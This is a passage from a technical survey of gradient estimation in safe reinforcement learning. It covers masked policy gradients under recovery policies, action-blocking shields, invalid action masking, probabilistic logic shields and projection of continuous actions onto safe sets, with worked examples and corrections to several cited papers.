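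The remaining conditions are technical. The main policy must give positive probability density to the actions it takes, and its log-probability must be differentiable in $\theta$. Episodes must be finite or rewards bounded, and the derivative and the integral must be interchangeable. A Gaussian policy with bounded means and log standard deviations meets all these conditions when rewards are bounded.

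### The two-state example again

Here $\mathcal M$ contains only $s_1$. An episode that ends with "slow" at $s_1$ has probability $1-p$, score $-p$ and return 1. An episode that goes through $s_2$ has probability $p$, score $1-p$ and return 2. The masked gradient averages

$$(1-p)(-p)\cdot 1+p(1-p)\cdot 2=p(1-p),$$

which is exactly the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}=1+p$. It is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training no longer stalls at $p=1/3$ as it did when the program scored the executed action.

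With the random recovery policy from the previous section, the masked gradient averages the correct 0.2 at $p=1/2$, whereas scoring the executed action gave 0.11. The program can compute the masked gradient without the recovery policy's probabilities, because the observed returns already reflect their effect.

### From the theorem to a PPO loss

The theorem multiplies every score by the return of the whole episode, which is noisy. As in an ordinary policy gradient, the program can drop the rewards that came before each scored action, including those from earlier recoveries, and subtract a baseline. Recovery steps have no score in the sum, so these changes need no justification there. In the example, subtracting the mixed policy's value of 1.5 at $s_1$ makes the gradient estimate from every episode exactly 0.25.

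PPO replaces the remaining return with the GAE advantage. The program has to compute this advantage over the full trajectory, including the recovery steps, and only then apply the mask. If it deletes the recovery steps first, "fast" in the example appears to end the episode with no reward, so its advantage becomes $-1.5$ and the average gradient $-0.25$. On a longer task, deletion also removes the discounting for the time spent in recovery. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the Ant's average recovery of 159 steps, rewards after the recovery would get about five times their correct weight.

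PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ needs no change, because at a safe step the main policy did choose the recorded action. Daneshmand and colleagues then average the usual clipped terms over $T_{\mathcal R}$, the set of safe steps:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|T_{\mathcal R}|}\sum_{t\in T_{\mathcal R}}\min\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big).$$

This differs from ordinary PPO only in the range of the sum and the number in front of it. The program flags each step as safe or recovery while collecting the data, then selects the safe steps before computing the ratios. This is more reliable than computing every ratio and multiplying the unwanted terms by zero, because a ratio at a recovery step can overflow to infinity, and zero times infinity gives NaN (not a number) in floating-point arithmetic.

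### Dividing by a random number of safe steps

The count $|T_{\mathcal R}|$ varies from batch to batch, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose two kinds of episode are equally common. One has ten safe steps, and its scores times advantages sum to 10. In the other, the robot tips over early, leaving two safe steps that sum to $-6$. The average sum is 2, so the true gradient is positive. If each batch holds one episode, dividing by the count gives 1 or $-3$, which average to $-1$, so the estimate has the wrong sign on average. With eight episodes per batch, the average is 0.22, and with very large batches it approaches $2/6\approx 0.33$.

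Daneshmand and colleagues analyse this bias by treating a batch as $B$ independent timesteps. Let $D$ be 1 on a safe step and 0 on a recovery step, let $g$ be one component of the masked score times the advantage, and let $g^*$ be its mean. They find that the estimator converges to $g^*/(1-\alpha)$, which is harmless because it only rescales the step. The relative error for a finite batch is

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\frac{\text{Cov}(g,D)}{(1-\alpha)\,g^*}\right)$$

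plus terms of order $1/B^2$. From the first term they calculate a relative bias of about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ with their minibatches of 256 steps, far below the sampling noise.

That figure leaves out the second term, which cancels the first. Since $g$ is zero on every recovery step, $gD=g$, so $\text{Cov}(g,D)=g^*-(1-\alpha)g^*=\alpha g^*$ and the bracket is zero. If the steps were independent, the average over safe steps would be unbiased as long as the batch contained at least one, because the safe steps in the batch would be a fair sample of all safe steps, however many there were.

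The bias arises because steps in the same episode are not independent. In the example with two kinds of episode, the longer safe stretches came with better gradients. The bias then shrinks with the number of independent episodes, so the $B$ in $O(1/B)$ should count those episodes. Daneshmand and colleagues collect 8,192 steps per update, and a full episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch may hold only about eight episodes' worth of data. Early in training, when recovery is frequent, the bias could be much larger than $10^{-3}$. Later the bias matters less because the number of recovery steps hardly varies. By the end of training, the recovery rate is zero to the reported precision on the Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and about 4.8% on the Go1.

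A fixed denominator removes the bias. If the program sets the masked terms to zero and divides by all $B$ steps, the expected update is exactly $g^*$, whether or not the steps are independent. However, updates shrink when few steps are safe. Daneshmand and colleagues keep the random denominator because it holds the size of the gradient steady while the recovery rate falls. Their optimiser, Adam, already rescales each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the shrinkage may have little effect in practice.

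### Which approximations remain

Daneshmand and colleagues claim that the estimator in the theorem is unbiased, but they do not claim this for their full training update. Ordinary PPO departs from the exact gradient in several ways, and masking does not remove these differences.

The largest source of bias is probably the critic. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, GAE multiplies a residual's weight by 0.94 for each step it lies in the future. A residual just after a 159-step recovery therefore has a weight of about 0.00005 in the advantage of the last safe action. That advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions during and just after the recovery, and any error in them biases the update.

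PPO also reuses each batch, here for ten passes, so after the first step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. The ratio corrects the action probabilities but not how often the policy visits each state, and clipping removes some terms from the gradient. Capping the gradient's norm, here at 0.5, can also change the direction of the average gradient, because it shrinks large gradients but not small ones.

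A less familiar gap comes from discounting. The exact gradient of a discounted return weights the score at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which is below 0.01 after 500 steps. PPO omits this factor and weights early and late steps equally, so its update is not the gradient of the discounted $J_{\text{mix}}$. Few users would want to restore the factor, since a robot should also walk well late in an episode.

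SafeExplorer adds two departures by design: the zeroed recovery rewards described earlier, and an imitation loss that has its own gradient.

### Jump starts and state-triggered shields

The proof uses nothing specific to falling robots, so other choices of $\mathcal M$ and $\mu$ give corollaries. One corollary covers *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, in which an existing guide policy acts for the first $h$ steps of each episode and the learner acts from then on. In the main version, $h$ starts large and falls each time performance passes a threshold. In another, $h$ is drawn at random. If the state includes the time, $\mathcal M$ is the set of states with $t\ge h$, and the masked gradient includes score terms only from the learner's part of the episode.

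*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a jump start as replacing the task's initial-state distribution with an easier one produced by the guide policy. The learner's episode begins at the handover, so the ordinary policy gradient applies. The guide's rewards come before any of the learner's actions, so they add noise but no bias. The gradient is unbiased for the return with the guide in place, which approaches the main-policy return only as $h$ falls to zero.

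The other corollary covers a shield that engages in certain states and always substitutes an action $\sigma(s)$ that does not depend on $\theta$. Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of states where the shield does not engage, and $\mu$ assigns probability 1 to $\sigma(s)$.

Some shields that seem to be action-triggered also qualify. The tank task of Alshiekh and colleagues has only two actions, so whenever the shield blocks one, the other is executed, whatever the main policy proposes. The executed action then does not depend on $\theta$, provided the state includes the shield's timer. The program must mask every such state, even when the main policy proposed the permitted action. If it masks only the steps where the shield replaced the proposed action, it still counts the scores of permitted proposals but omits those of blocked ones, so the scores no longer cancel and the gradient is biased for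 $J_{\text{mix}}$.

### Earlier versions of the result

The idea of training one controller while others take turns goes back to *options*. An option is a sub-policy that runs until a stopping rule ends it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), by Bacon, Harb and Precup, derives a gradient for the parameters inside options, which *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) writes as

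$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s,o)\,Q(s,o,a)\big],$$

where $o$ is the active option and $Q(s,o,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ under it. The derivation assumes that $\theta$ appears only in the options' action probabilities and not in the rules for stopping them. This matches the requirement that the safe region's boundary not depend on $\theta$.

The masked gradient follows from the option framework if the main policy is one option, the recovery policy is another, and only the main policy depends on $\theta$. The recovery policy then contributes nothing to the gradient. Daneshmand and colleagues say that the option results exclude, by assumption, external controllers without a density. The option-critic trains all its options, but extending it to a frozen option takes little change. Its proof differentiates the action probabilities before introducing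 any logarithm, and a frozen option's derivative is zero. With discrete actions, this already covers deterministic recovery. The masked policy gradient theorem adds an explicit treatment of continuous actions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, were the first of these groups to use the mask for safety. They trained a drone to fly around obstacles while an expert could take over at any step with a state-dependent probability $\mathcal G(s)$. Their loss sums only over the steps the drone's own policy controlled, but the value function learns from all steps, so the drone learns to avoid situations that lead to a takeover. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each step under the expert's control, so their gradient is that of the mixed-policy return with the penalty included.

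Their derivation gives each score the weight

$$K(s,a)=\frac{(1-\mathcal G(s))\,\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a|s)}.$$

Since they did not know $\mathcal G$, they replaced $K$ with 1 if the policy had been in control and 0 if the expert had. This causes no bias if the expert decides whether to take over without looking at the proposed action, although they warned that it could cause large errors when $\mathcal G$ is far from both 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, $K(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy was in control, given the state and the executed action, so the 0-or-1 mask equals $K$ on average. Treating the expert's decision as part of the state also brings the problem, including the penalty, under the theorem.

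Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, came closest to the later theorem. They trained a controller that decides which data packets a network sends next. Queues can grow without limit, and a neural network tends to choose badly when queues are longer than any it has trained on, which makes them longer still. So when the total backlog passes a threshold, a classical rule $\pi_0$ takes over until the backlog falls. One such rule, MaxWeight, activates the link with the largest product of queue length and capacity. In a wireless network with four users, they estimated a threshold of 22 packets.

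With $I(s)=1$ where the classical rule acts and $\pi_I$ for the mixed policy, their result for the long-run average backlog $\eta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\eta(\pi_I)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d(\pi_I),\,a\sim\pi_I}\big[(1-I(s))\,Q^{\pi_I}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

where $d(\pi_I)$ is the distribution of states the network settles into and $Q^{\pi_I}$ is the mixed policy's action value. This is the masked gradient for a different kind of return. The factor $1-I(s)$ is the mask. Rewards or costs that arise during an intervention enter through $Q^{\pi_I}$, just as they enter through $R(\tau)$ in the version by Daneshmand and colleagues. The formula never evaluates the probabilities of $\pi_0$, and MaxWeight is deterministic apart from ties, so Wigmore and colleagues were already using the masked gradient with a deterministic fallback.

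They also had most of the practical algorithm. Their PPO version masks the policy loss, uses advantages of the mixed policy and trains the critic on every step. It divides by the fixed rollout length, so it avoids the normaliser bias. The printed loss contains a slip that matters for implementation. The loss takes the larger of two terms because the aim is to reduce cost. But its clipping limits, $(1+\epsilon)\hat A$ for positive advantages and $(1-\epsilon)\hat A$ for negative ones, belong to a loss that takes the smaller. When the ratio is near 1, the limit is always the larger term, so the gradient is zero. Swapping $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ corrects this.

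Their proof is narrower than the later one because it sums over discrete actions and requires the network to reach a steady state. They guarantee a steady state by requiring that $\pi_0$ keep the queues stable and that the learning region be finite. The later theorem uses an episodic return, which needs no such condition, so it holds even for a recovery policy that always fails.

In March 2026, *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* derived the mask again, citing Wang and colleagues, for a controller that a language model helps to write. The derivation is for policy gradients, although the paper's algorithm is off-policy. Daneshmand and colleagues, whose paper followed in July, cite neither Wang and colleagues nor Wigmore and colleagues. The central formula was not new in 2026, but their contribution to the theory is a short proof for episodic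 returns that covers continuous actions and any recovery policy independent of $\theta$, with the two corollaries.

Developers of language-model agents use the same kind of mask. An agent's transcript mixes text the model wrote with text returned by a search engine or another tool. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises computing the loss only on the tokens the model wrote. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that without the mask, unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in the gradient.

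## Shields that block discrete actions

The masked gradient works because the state alone decides which controller acts. With a post-shield, the proposed action matters too. Let $\mathcal A(s)$ be the set of allowed actions and $\mu(a|s)$ the distribution of the shield's substitute for a blocked proposal, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. The executed action then has the distribution

$$\pi'(a|s)=\mathbb 1[a\in\mathcal A(s)]\,\pi_\theta(a|s)+w_\theta(s)\,\mu(a|s),\qquad w_\theta(s)=\sum_{b\notin\mathcal A(s)}\pi_\theta(b|s).$$

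The weight $w_\theta(s)$ is the probability that the main policy proposes a blocked action. Because this weight depends on $\theta$, the masked-gradient theorem of Daneshmand and colleagues doesn't apply.

### Dropping the blocked steps

It is tempting to apply the mask anyway, by treating each step where the shield fired as a recovery step and leaving out its score. The derivative of $\pi'$ shows what this loses. At a single state, the correct contribution to $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ is

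$$\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi'(a|s)\,Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a)=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A(s)}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a)+\nabla_\theta w_\theta(s)\,Q_\mu(s),$$

where $Q_\mu(s)$ is the expected return when the correction runs. Dropping the blocked steps keeps the first term and discards the second.

Dropping blocked steps from the data can reverse the sign of the policy gradient. Suppose a task has one state and one step, and the main policy proposes a blocked action with probability $p$, the logistic function of $\theta$, and an allowed action otherwise. The allowed action has reward 1, and the shield replaces the blocked action with a correction that has reward 2. So $J_{\text{mix}}=1+p$, and its gradient at $p=1/2$ is $+0.25$. If the program drops the blocked steps, only the allowed steps remain, each with score $-0.5$ and return 1. They make up half of the original steps, so the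 update averaged over all the original steps is $-0.25$.

An exact baseline corrects the sign of the average update but not its size. The mixed policy's value is 1.5, so the allowed steps now have weight $1-1.5=-0.5$, and the average update is $+0.125$, half the true gradient. For general $p$, the average update is $p$ times the true gradient, so the main policy learns less about blocked proposals when they are rarer.

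With a baseline $b(s)$, the bias at each state is

$$\big(b(s)-Q_\mu(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta w_\theta(s).$$

A baseline of 2 would remove it in the example, because the correction earns 2. But an ordinary critic learns the value of the state rather than that of the correction.

The expected update here moved from $-0.25$ to $+0.125$ when only the baseline changed. With a correct estimator, the expected update doesn't depend on the baseline, because the baseline multiplies scores that average to zero. A quick test is therefore to average the scores the program uses over a large batch and check whether the result is zero within sampling error. If it isn't, the estimator is biased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ under most baselines. Passing the test doesn't show that the estimator is unbiased, because a program that sets some rewards to zero would also pass. Its scores still average to zero, but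 its objective has changed.

The same mistake is possible in training language-model agents. In *MRC-MMAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to play several roles, such as solving a problem and inspecting the answer. They show that scoring only the role that seems responsible for the outcome, instead of every token the model wrote, changes the objective, because the choice of role depends on what the model generated. Masking blocked proposals changes the objective for the same reason.

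### Scoring the proposal or the executed distribution

One valid estimator takes the score of the proposed action at every step, including blocked steps, and weights it by the return that followed. As with state-triggered recovery, this works because we can treat the override as part of the environment. In the example, the average is $0.5\times(-0.5)\times1+0.5\times0.5\times2=0.25$. The estimator is unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$, and the program only has to log the proposed action. The scores at overridden steps carry the missing term here, whereas under a state-triggered override they added only noise.

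The other valid estimator differentiates $\log\pi'$ itself. Recall the car whose policy brakes with probability 0.2, coasts with 0.3 and accelerates with 0.5, while the shield turns acceleration into braking. When the car brakes, there is a 2/7 chance that the main policy proposed braking and a 5/7 chance that it proposed accelerating. The gradient of $\log\pi'(\text{brake}|s)$ is the average of the two proposals' scores with those weights:

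$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi'(a|s)=\sum_{a'}\Pr(a'\mid a,s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'|s).$$

Suppose braking has a reward of 1 and coasting has a reward of 0, and the policy is a softmax with one parameter (a *logit*) per action. The table gives the expected update to each logit, without a baseline.

| What the program scores | Brake | Coast | Accelerate | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action under $\pi_\theta$ | 0.56 | −0.21 | −0.35 | 0.21 |
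| Proposed action under $\pi_\theta$ | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Executed action under $\pi'$ | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The last two rows give the true gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$, which makes acceleration more likely because proposing acceleration is a way to make this car brake. The first row has the wrong sign for acceleration. Using an exact critic, with a baseline of 0.7, changes that row to 0.21, −0.21 and 0, which is still wrong. An exact critic removed the bias under deterministic recovery, but it doesn't here because several actions can still run in the same state.

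*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves that averaging over proposals never increases the variance for any fixed rule that turns proposals into executed actions, provided that rewards and dynamics depend only on the executed action. Averaging removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between proposals with the same outcome. In the car example, the variance falls by a factor of ten without a baseline, but only from 0.079 to 0.053 with the exact baseline. In the one-state example, the variance stays the same because only one proposal can lead to each outcome.

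If the designer adds a penalty for blocked proposals, the reward depends on the proposal as well as the executed action, so the program should go back to scoring proposals. The executed-distribution estimator also needs more information. It requires every proposal that the shield would have turned into the executed action, along with the probability $\mu(a|s)$ if the correction is random. Getting this information takes almost no computation with five actions and an explicit list of allowed ones, but it could take a lot if the shield simulates the future to judge each action.

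### Masking before the policy chooses

A pre-shield removes the blocked actions first, and the main policy chooses among the rest:

$$\pi'(a|s)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{1-w_\theta(s)}\quad\text{for }a\in\mathcal A(s).$$

Its score has one more term than the main policy's own score:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi'(a|s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\nabla_\theta\log\big(1-w_\theta(s)\big).$$

Game-playing systems used such masks for years before *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explained why the gradient is correct. Programs usually mask an action by replacing its logit with a huge negative number. In any given state, this either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy is therefore differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to it, and the estimator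 is unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$, the gradient of the return with the mask on.

In one example, a policy has four actions with equal logits, and the third action is invalid. If the first action is taken, its score with respect to the logits is $(0.67,-0.33,0,-0.33)$ under the masked policy and $(0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25)$ under the unmasked policy. The masked score is zero for the invalid action's logit.

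The common error is to sample from the masked policy and then differentiate the unmasked one. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In their example every action pays 1, so the true gradient is zero, yet the naive update averages $(0.08,0.08,-0.25,0.08)$. In general, its bias is

$$\big(V_{\text{mix}}(s)-b(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(1-w_\theta(s)\big).$$

The extra term vanishes if the baseline is exact. If the critic's prediction is too low, as it often is early in training when rewards are positive, the term pushes the main policy away from blocked actions, and if the prediction is too high, towards them. Naive masking therefore acts like a penalty or bonus whose size depends on the critic's current error.

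Huang and Ontañón's experiment fits this picture reasonably well. They trained PPO agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with four random seeds per setting. They masked invalid choices of which unit to command and which location to attack. On the largest map, the agent chose a unit from 576 positions, of which usually only two were valid.

| Map | Return, correct mask | Return, naive mask | Training needed, correct mask | Training needed, naive mask |
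|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11.5% | 30.6% |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 18.4% | 49.1% |

The last two columns give the share of the training run that passed before the average return reached 40. With naive masking, the agent still learned the task, and on the smallest map it even found extra resources on the far side. But learning slowed down much more as the map grew. Huang and Ontañón also measured far larger changes in the policy between updates. Some of that change may have been probability moving away from the masked actions, which wouldn't affect what the agent did. Four seeds on one easy task are too little evidence to tell how much harm the bias does elsewhere.

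The same error can also arise in PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities. If the new probability ignores the mask and the old one includes it, the ratio starts at $1-w_\theta(s)$ instead of 1. At $w_\theta=0.5$, actions with positive advantages get half their proper gradient, and those with negative advantages get none because of clipping. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), which trains a dialogue model to choose from a fixed list of strategies, avoids this by computing both probabilities over the same restricted list.

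This mistake is also easy to make when writing out the formulas. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) correctly defines its masked policy as a softmax over the adjusted logits, but then states that each available action keeps its original probability, which is false whenever the mask removes anything. Code that followed the second formula would do naive masking.

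A shield that **resamples until a proposal passes** gives the same action distribution as a pre-shield. If the program scores only the accepted draw with $\pi_\theta$, this is naive masking again. Scoring every draw, including the rejected ones, is unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ because the scores of the rejected draws add up, on average, to the missing term, $-\nabla_\theta\log(1-w_\theta)$. The renormalised score has the same mean and less variance, so it is the better choice when the shield can list its allowed actions.

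Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a variant in which the learner submits a ranked list of actions, the shield takes the first safe one, and the learner updates on all the rejected actions at once. If a policy-gradient learner fills the list by sampling without replacement, it must compute each action's score from the probabilities renormalized after removing the earlier entries.

### An unbiased gradient can still suppress useful actions

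Without a mask, the environment often treats an invalid action as a wasted move. Computing the policy gradient from the proposed actions, including invalid ones, is unbiased for the return the agent actually gets, but it can still suppress actions the agent will need later. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent in a corridor that leads to a staircase. "Descend" is useless at every step of the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the network shares its parameters across states, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached and where it is the only action that works.

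The paper proves a bound for softmax policies whose logits are linear in shared features. With $n$ actions, after $T$ updates the probability of the invalid action in the unvisited state is at most $e^{-K_T}/n$, where $K_T$ grows with each update that lowers that action's logit. The paper requires only that the invalid action be worse than the best valid one. This condition looks too weak, because a softmax gradient lowers an action's logit only if the action is worse than the policy's *average*. Invalid actions that waste a move will usually be worse than average too.

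A post-shield whose corrections earn little should cause the same trouble if the program scores proposals. Renormalised masking puts no pressure on a blocked action's logit, so it avoids this. That is a reason to prefer masking even where both estimators are unbiased for their own mixed-policy returns. (The two returns differ, since a pre-shield redistributes the blocked probability over the allowed actions and a post-shield sends it to $\mu$.)

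### Probabilistic logic shields

So far an action has been either allowed or blocked. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace this with a probability. Neural networks read the sensors and estimate facts such as "there is an obstacle in front, with probability 0.8". A short logic program contains rules such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9". Together they give $P(\text{safe}|s,a)$, which here is $1-0.8\times0.9=0.28$ for accelerating. The shield then reweights the main policy:

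$$\pi^+(a|s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)},\qquad P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)=\sum_a P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Suppose the main policy accelerates half the time and its other actions are always safe. Then $P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)=0.64$, and the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to $0.14/0.64\approx0.22$. The probability of a safe action rises to 0.84. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary masking, with $P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$ in place of $1-w_\theta(s)$.

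The gradient estimator uses the score of the reweighted policy, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta-\nabla_\theta\log P_\pi(\text{safe}|s)$. With the sensor networks held fixed, the estimator is unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$, the gradient of the return with the probabilistic shield on.

Unsafe actions can still happen under such a shield, and if they earn high reward, the gradient will make them more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)$, with an adjustable weight. The printed update subtracts the gradient of $\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}|s)$, which would make the policy less safe under gradient ascent. An implementation should add the term instead. With any positive weight, the combined update is biased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$. It isn't quite the gradient of return plus expected safety either, because the safety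 term ignores how an action changes which states come later.

The experiments cover two configurations each of a star-collecting game, a version of Pacman and a car-racing task, with five seeds. The main baseline is a rejection shield that resamples actions until one passes the safety check. With perfect sensors, the probabilistic shield had 25.7% fewer violations and 4.8% more return than the rejection shield. With noisy sensors, it had 24.5% fewer violations and 6.5% more return. In car racing, the rejection shield had 18% more violations than plain PPO without a shield, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia.

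These results don't isolate the effect of the corrected score, because the two methods also differ in how they use sensor probabilities and only one has a safety loss. Even with perfect sensors, the full method had 10.8% fewer violations than the version without the safety loss. If all the safety probabilities had been 0 or 1, the loss would have been constant and made no difference. So the rules probably still contained some probabilities between 0 and 1 even with "perfect sensors".

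Looking further ahead improves safety, but computation time rises quickly. In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut normalised violations from 0.82 to 0.57. The time for one evaluation of the program rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and at four steps it reached 27 seconds.

Yang and colleagues also claim that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect, and that rejection shields lack this guarantee. The first claim is too strong, because the policy gradient theorem they cite gives the right direction for $J_{\text{mix}}$, but following it with a neural network leads at best to a local optimum. They are right that scoring only the accepted action with $\pi_\theta$ is a mismatch. They blame the failure on blocked actions never being executed, but that matters only for learning the return without the shield. For $J_{\text{mix}}$, the problem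 is the missing normalising term, which a rejection shield can supply without being differentiated if it can list its allowed actions.

### Masks that change or depend on the past

All of these gradients assume that the mask doesn't change when $\theta$ changes. A shield learned from data can still satisfy this. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start out knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent gathers experience, their program narrows its estimates of these probabilities and recomputes the shield. A cautious version assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data, so it tends to block many actions at first and fewer later. Their prototype uses Q-learning, but they expect the method to work with most other algorithms.

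With a policy gradient, the shield should stay fixed while the program collects a batch, as the legged robots' growing safe region did. The program should also store each step's mask with the data. If it recomputes the shield before the update and applies the new mask to old steps, any action that the old mask allowed but the new one blocks gets a probability ratio of zero.

Masks built from the current policy are riskier because a small change in $\theta$ could add or remove an allowed action, and the score would not include that effect. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) restricts a language model to its most probable words, but takes the list from a copy of the model that it refreshes only periodically. The mask is constant between refreshes, so the masked gradient is correct. A validity predictor that shares layers with the policy would raise the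 same problem, because updating the policy could also change the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues train such a predictor, but they use the true mask during training and the predicted mask only afterwards.

A mask may also depend on the past. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a case where each of two risky actions is acceptable alone, but a policy that takes both exceeds the permitted risk. Whether to allow the second depends on whether the agent took the first, so a shield without memory can't make that decision correctly. If the program logs the mask applied at each step and uses full returns, the gradient estimate stays unbiased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ even when the policy's input omits the shield's memory. But if the critic's input also omits that memory, the critic gives the same prediction for situations with different futures, and with $\lambda$ below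 1 those errors enter the gradient.

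## Projection of continuous actions onto a safe set

A shield can list the safe actions when there are only a few to choose from, but not when an action is a speed or a set of motor torques. Filters for continuous actions therefore usually project the proposed action $a'$ onto the safe set $C(s)$, executing the closest safe action, $\Phi_s(a')$. If $C(s)$ is convex, there is only one closest action. Like a post-shield, such a filter can map many proposals to the same action. With continuous actions, this makes the executed action's score hard to define, and it can make the policy gradient nearly zero even when the estimate is unbiased.

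### A Gaussian piled up at the boundary

In the cart example, the speed toward the wall may not exceed 0.2 metres per second. If the main policy draws its proposals from a Gaussian with mean $m=0.3$ and standard deviation 0.1, about 84% of them exceed the limit, and the filter changes each of these to exactly 0.2. The other 16% pass unchanged. The executed speed therefore has a spike of probability 0.84 at 0.2, which no ordinary density can represent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) calls this a "Dirac-like" structure. With several action dimensions, the probability of the unsafe proposals collects on the surface of the safe set, and its distribution there usually has no closed formula.

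One can still evaluate the original Gaussian's log-density at 0.2 and use its gradient as the score, but the resulting gradient estimate is biased. If the reward equals the executed speed, a small increase in $m$ raises the reward only when the proposal is below the limit, so the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ with respect to $m$ is 0.16. The estimate based on the executed action's score averages $-2.0$ without a baseline and 0.07 with an exact baseline.

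### Scoring the proposed action

Gros and colleagues proved that the program can avoid the spike altogether:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'|s)\,A_{\text{mix}}(s,\Phi_s(a'))\big].$$

The estimator evaluates the score at the proposed action and the advantage at the executed action. It is unbiased for the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$, and its average in the cart example is 0.16.

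The proof replaces the hard boundary with a smooth barrier that grows steeply near the edge of the safe set. The smoothed filter is locally invertible, so the executed action has an ordinary density, equal to the proposal's density times a factor for how much the filter stretches or squeezes the action space. That factor doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the executed action has the same score as the proposal. The result follows in the limit as the barrier becomes hard.

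A shorter argument treats the projection as part of the environment, as with post-shields, so the projection appears in the return but not in the score. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) uses this argument. It assumes a deterministic projection, but a random filter would also work if its randomness didn't depend on $\theta$.

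Gros and colleagues extend the result to filters based on model predictive control, which plan several steps ahead and execute the first action of the plan. The planning cost must not depend on $\theta$. If it also penalized later planned actions for differing from the main policy's, it would depend on $\theta$ and the formula would miss a term.

Training without the filter and projecting afterwards can perform worse than training with it, because the safe action closest to the unrestricted optimum need not be the best safe action. Suppose the return from forward speed $a_1$ and sideways speed $a_2$ is $-10(a_1+a_2-1)^2-(a_1-a_2-1)^2$. The unrestricted optimum is $(1,0)$. If the filter forbids forward motion, projection gives $(0,0)$, with a return of $-11$, while the best safe action is about $(0,0.82)$, with a return of about $-3.6$.

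### Lower variance for clipped actions

The simplest projection clips each action dimension to an interval, as most simulated robots do with motor commands. With clipping, the probability that accumulates at each limit has a formula. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) replaces the score of any proposal above the upper limit $\beta$ with $\nabla_\theta\log\Pr(a'\ge\beta\,|\,s)$, and treats the lower limit the same way. This averages the score over the proposals that clip to the same action, so it keeps the mean of the gradient estimate and cannot increase its variance. Eisenach and colleagues later generalised this averaging.

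In the cart example, the variance falls from 3.07 to 0.95 without a baseline, but only from 0.320 to 0.317 with an exact one. Fujita and Maeda ran PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm with larger batches, on ten simulated robotics tasks with 50 seeds each. Over a million steps, the area under the learning curve was significantly larger on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO.

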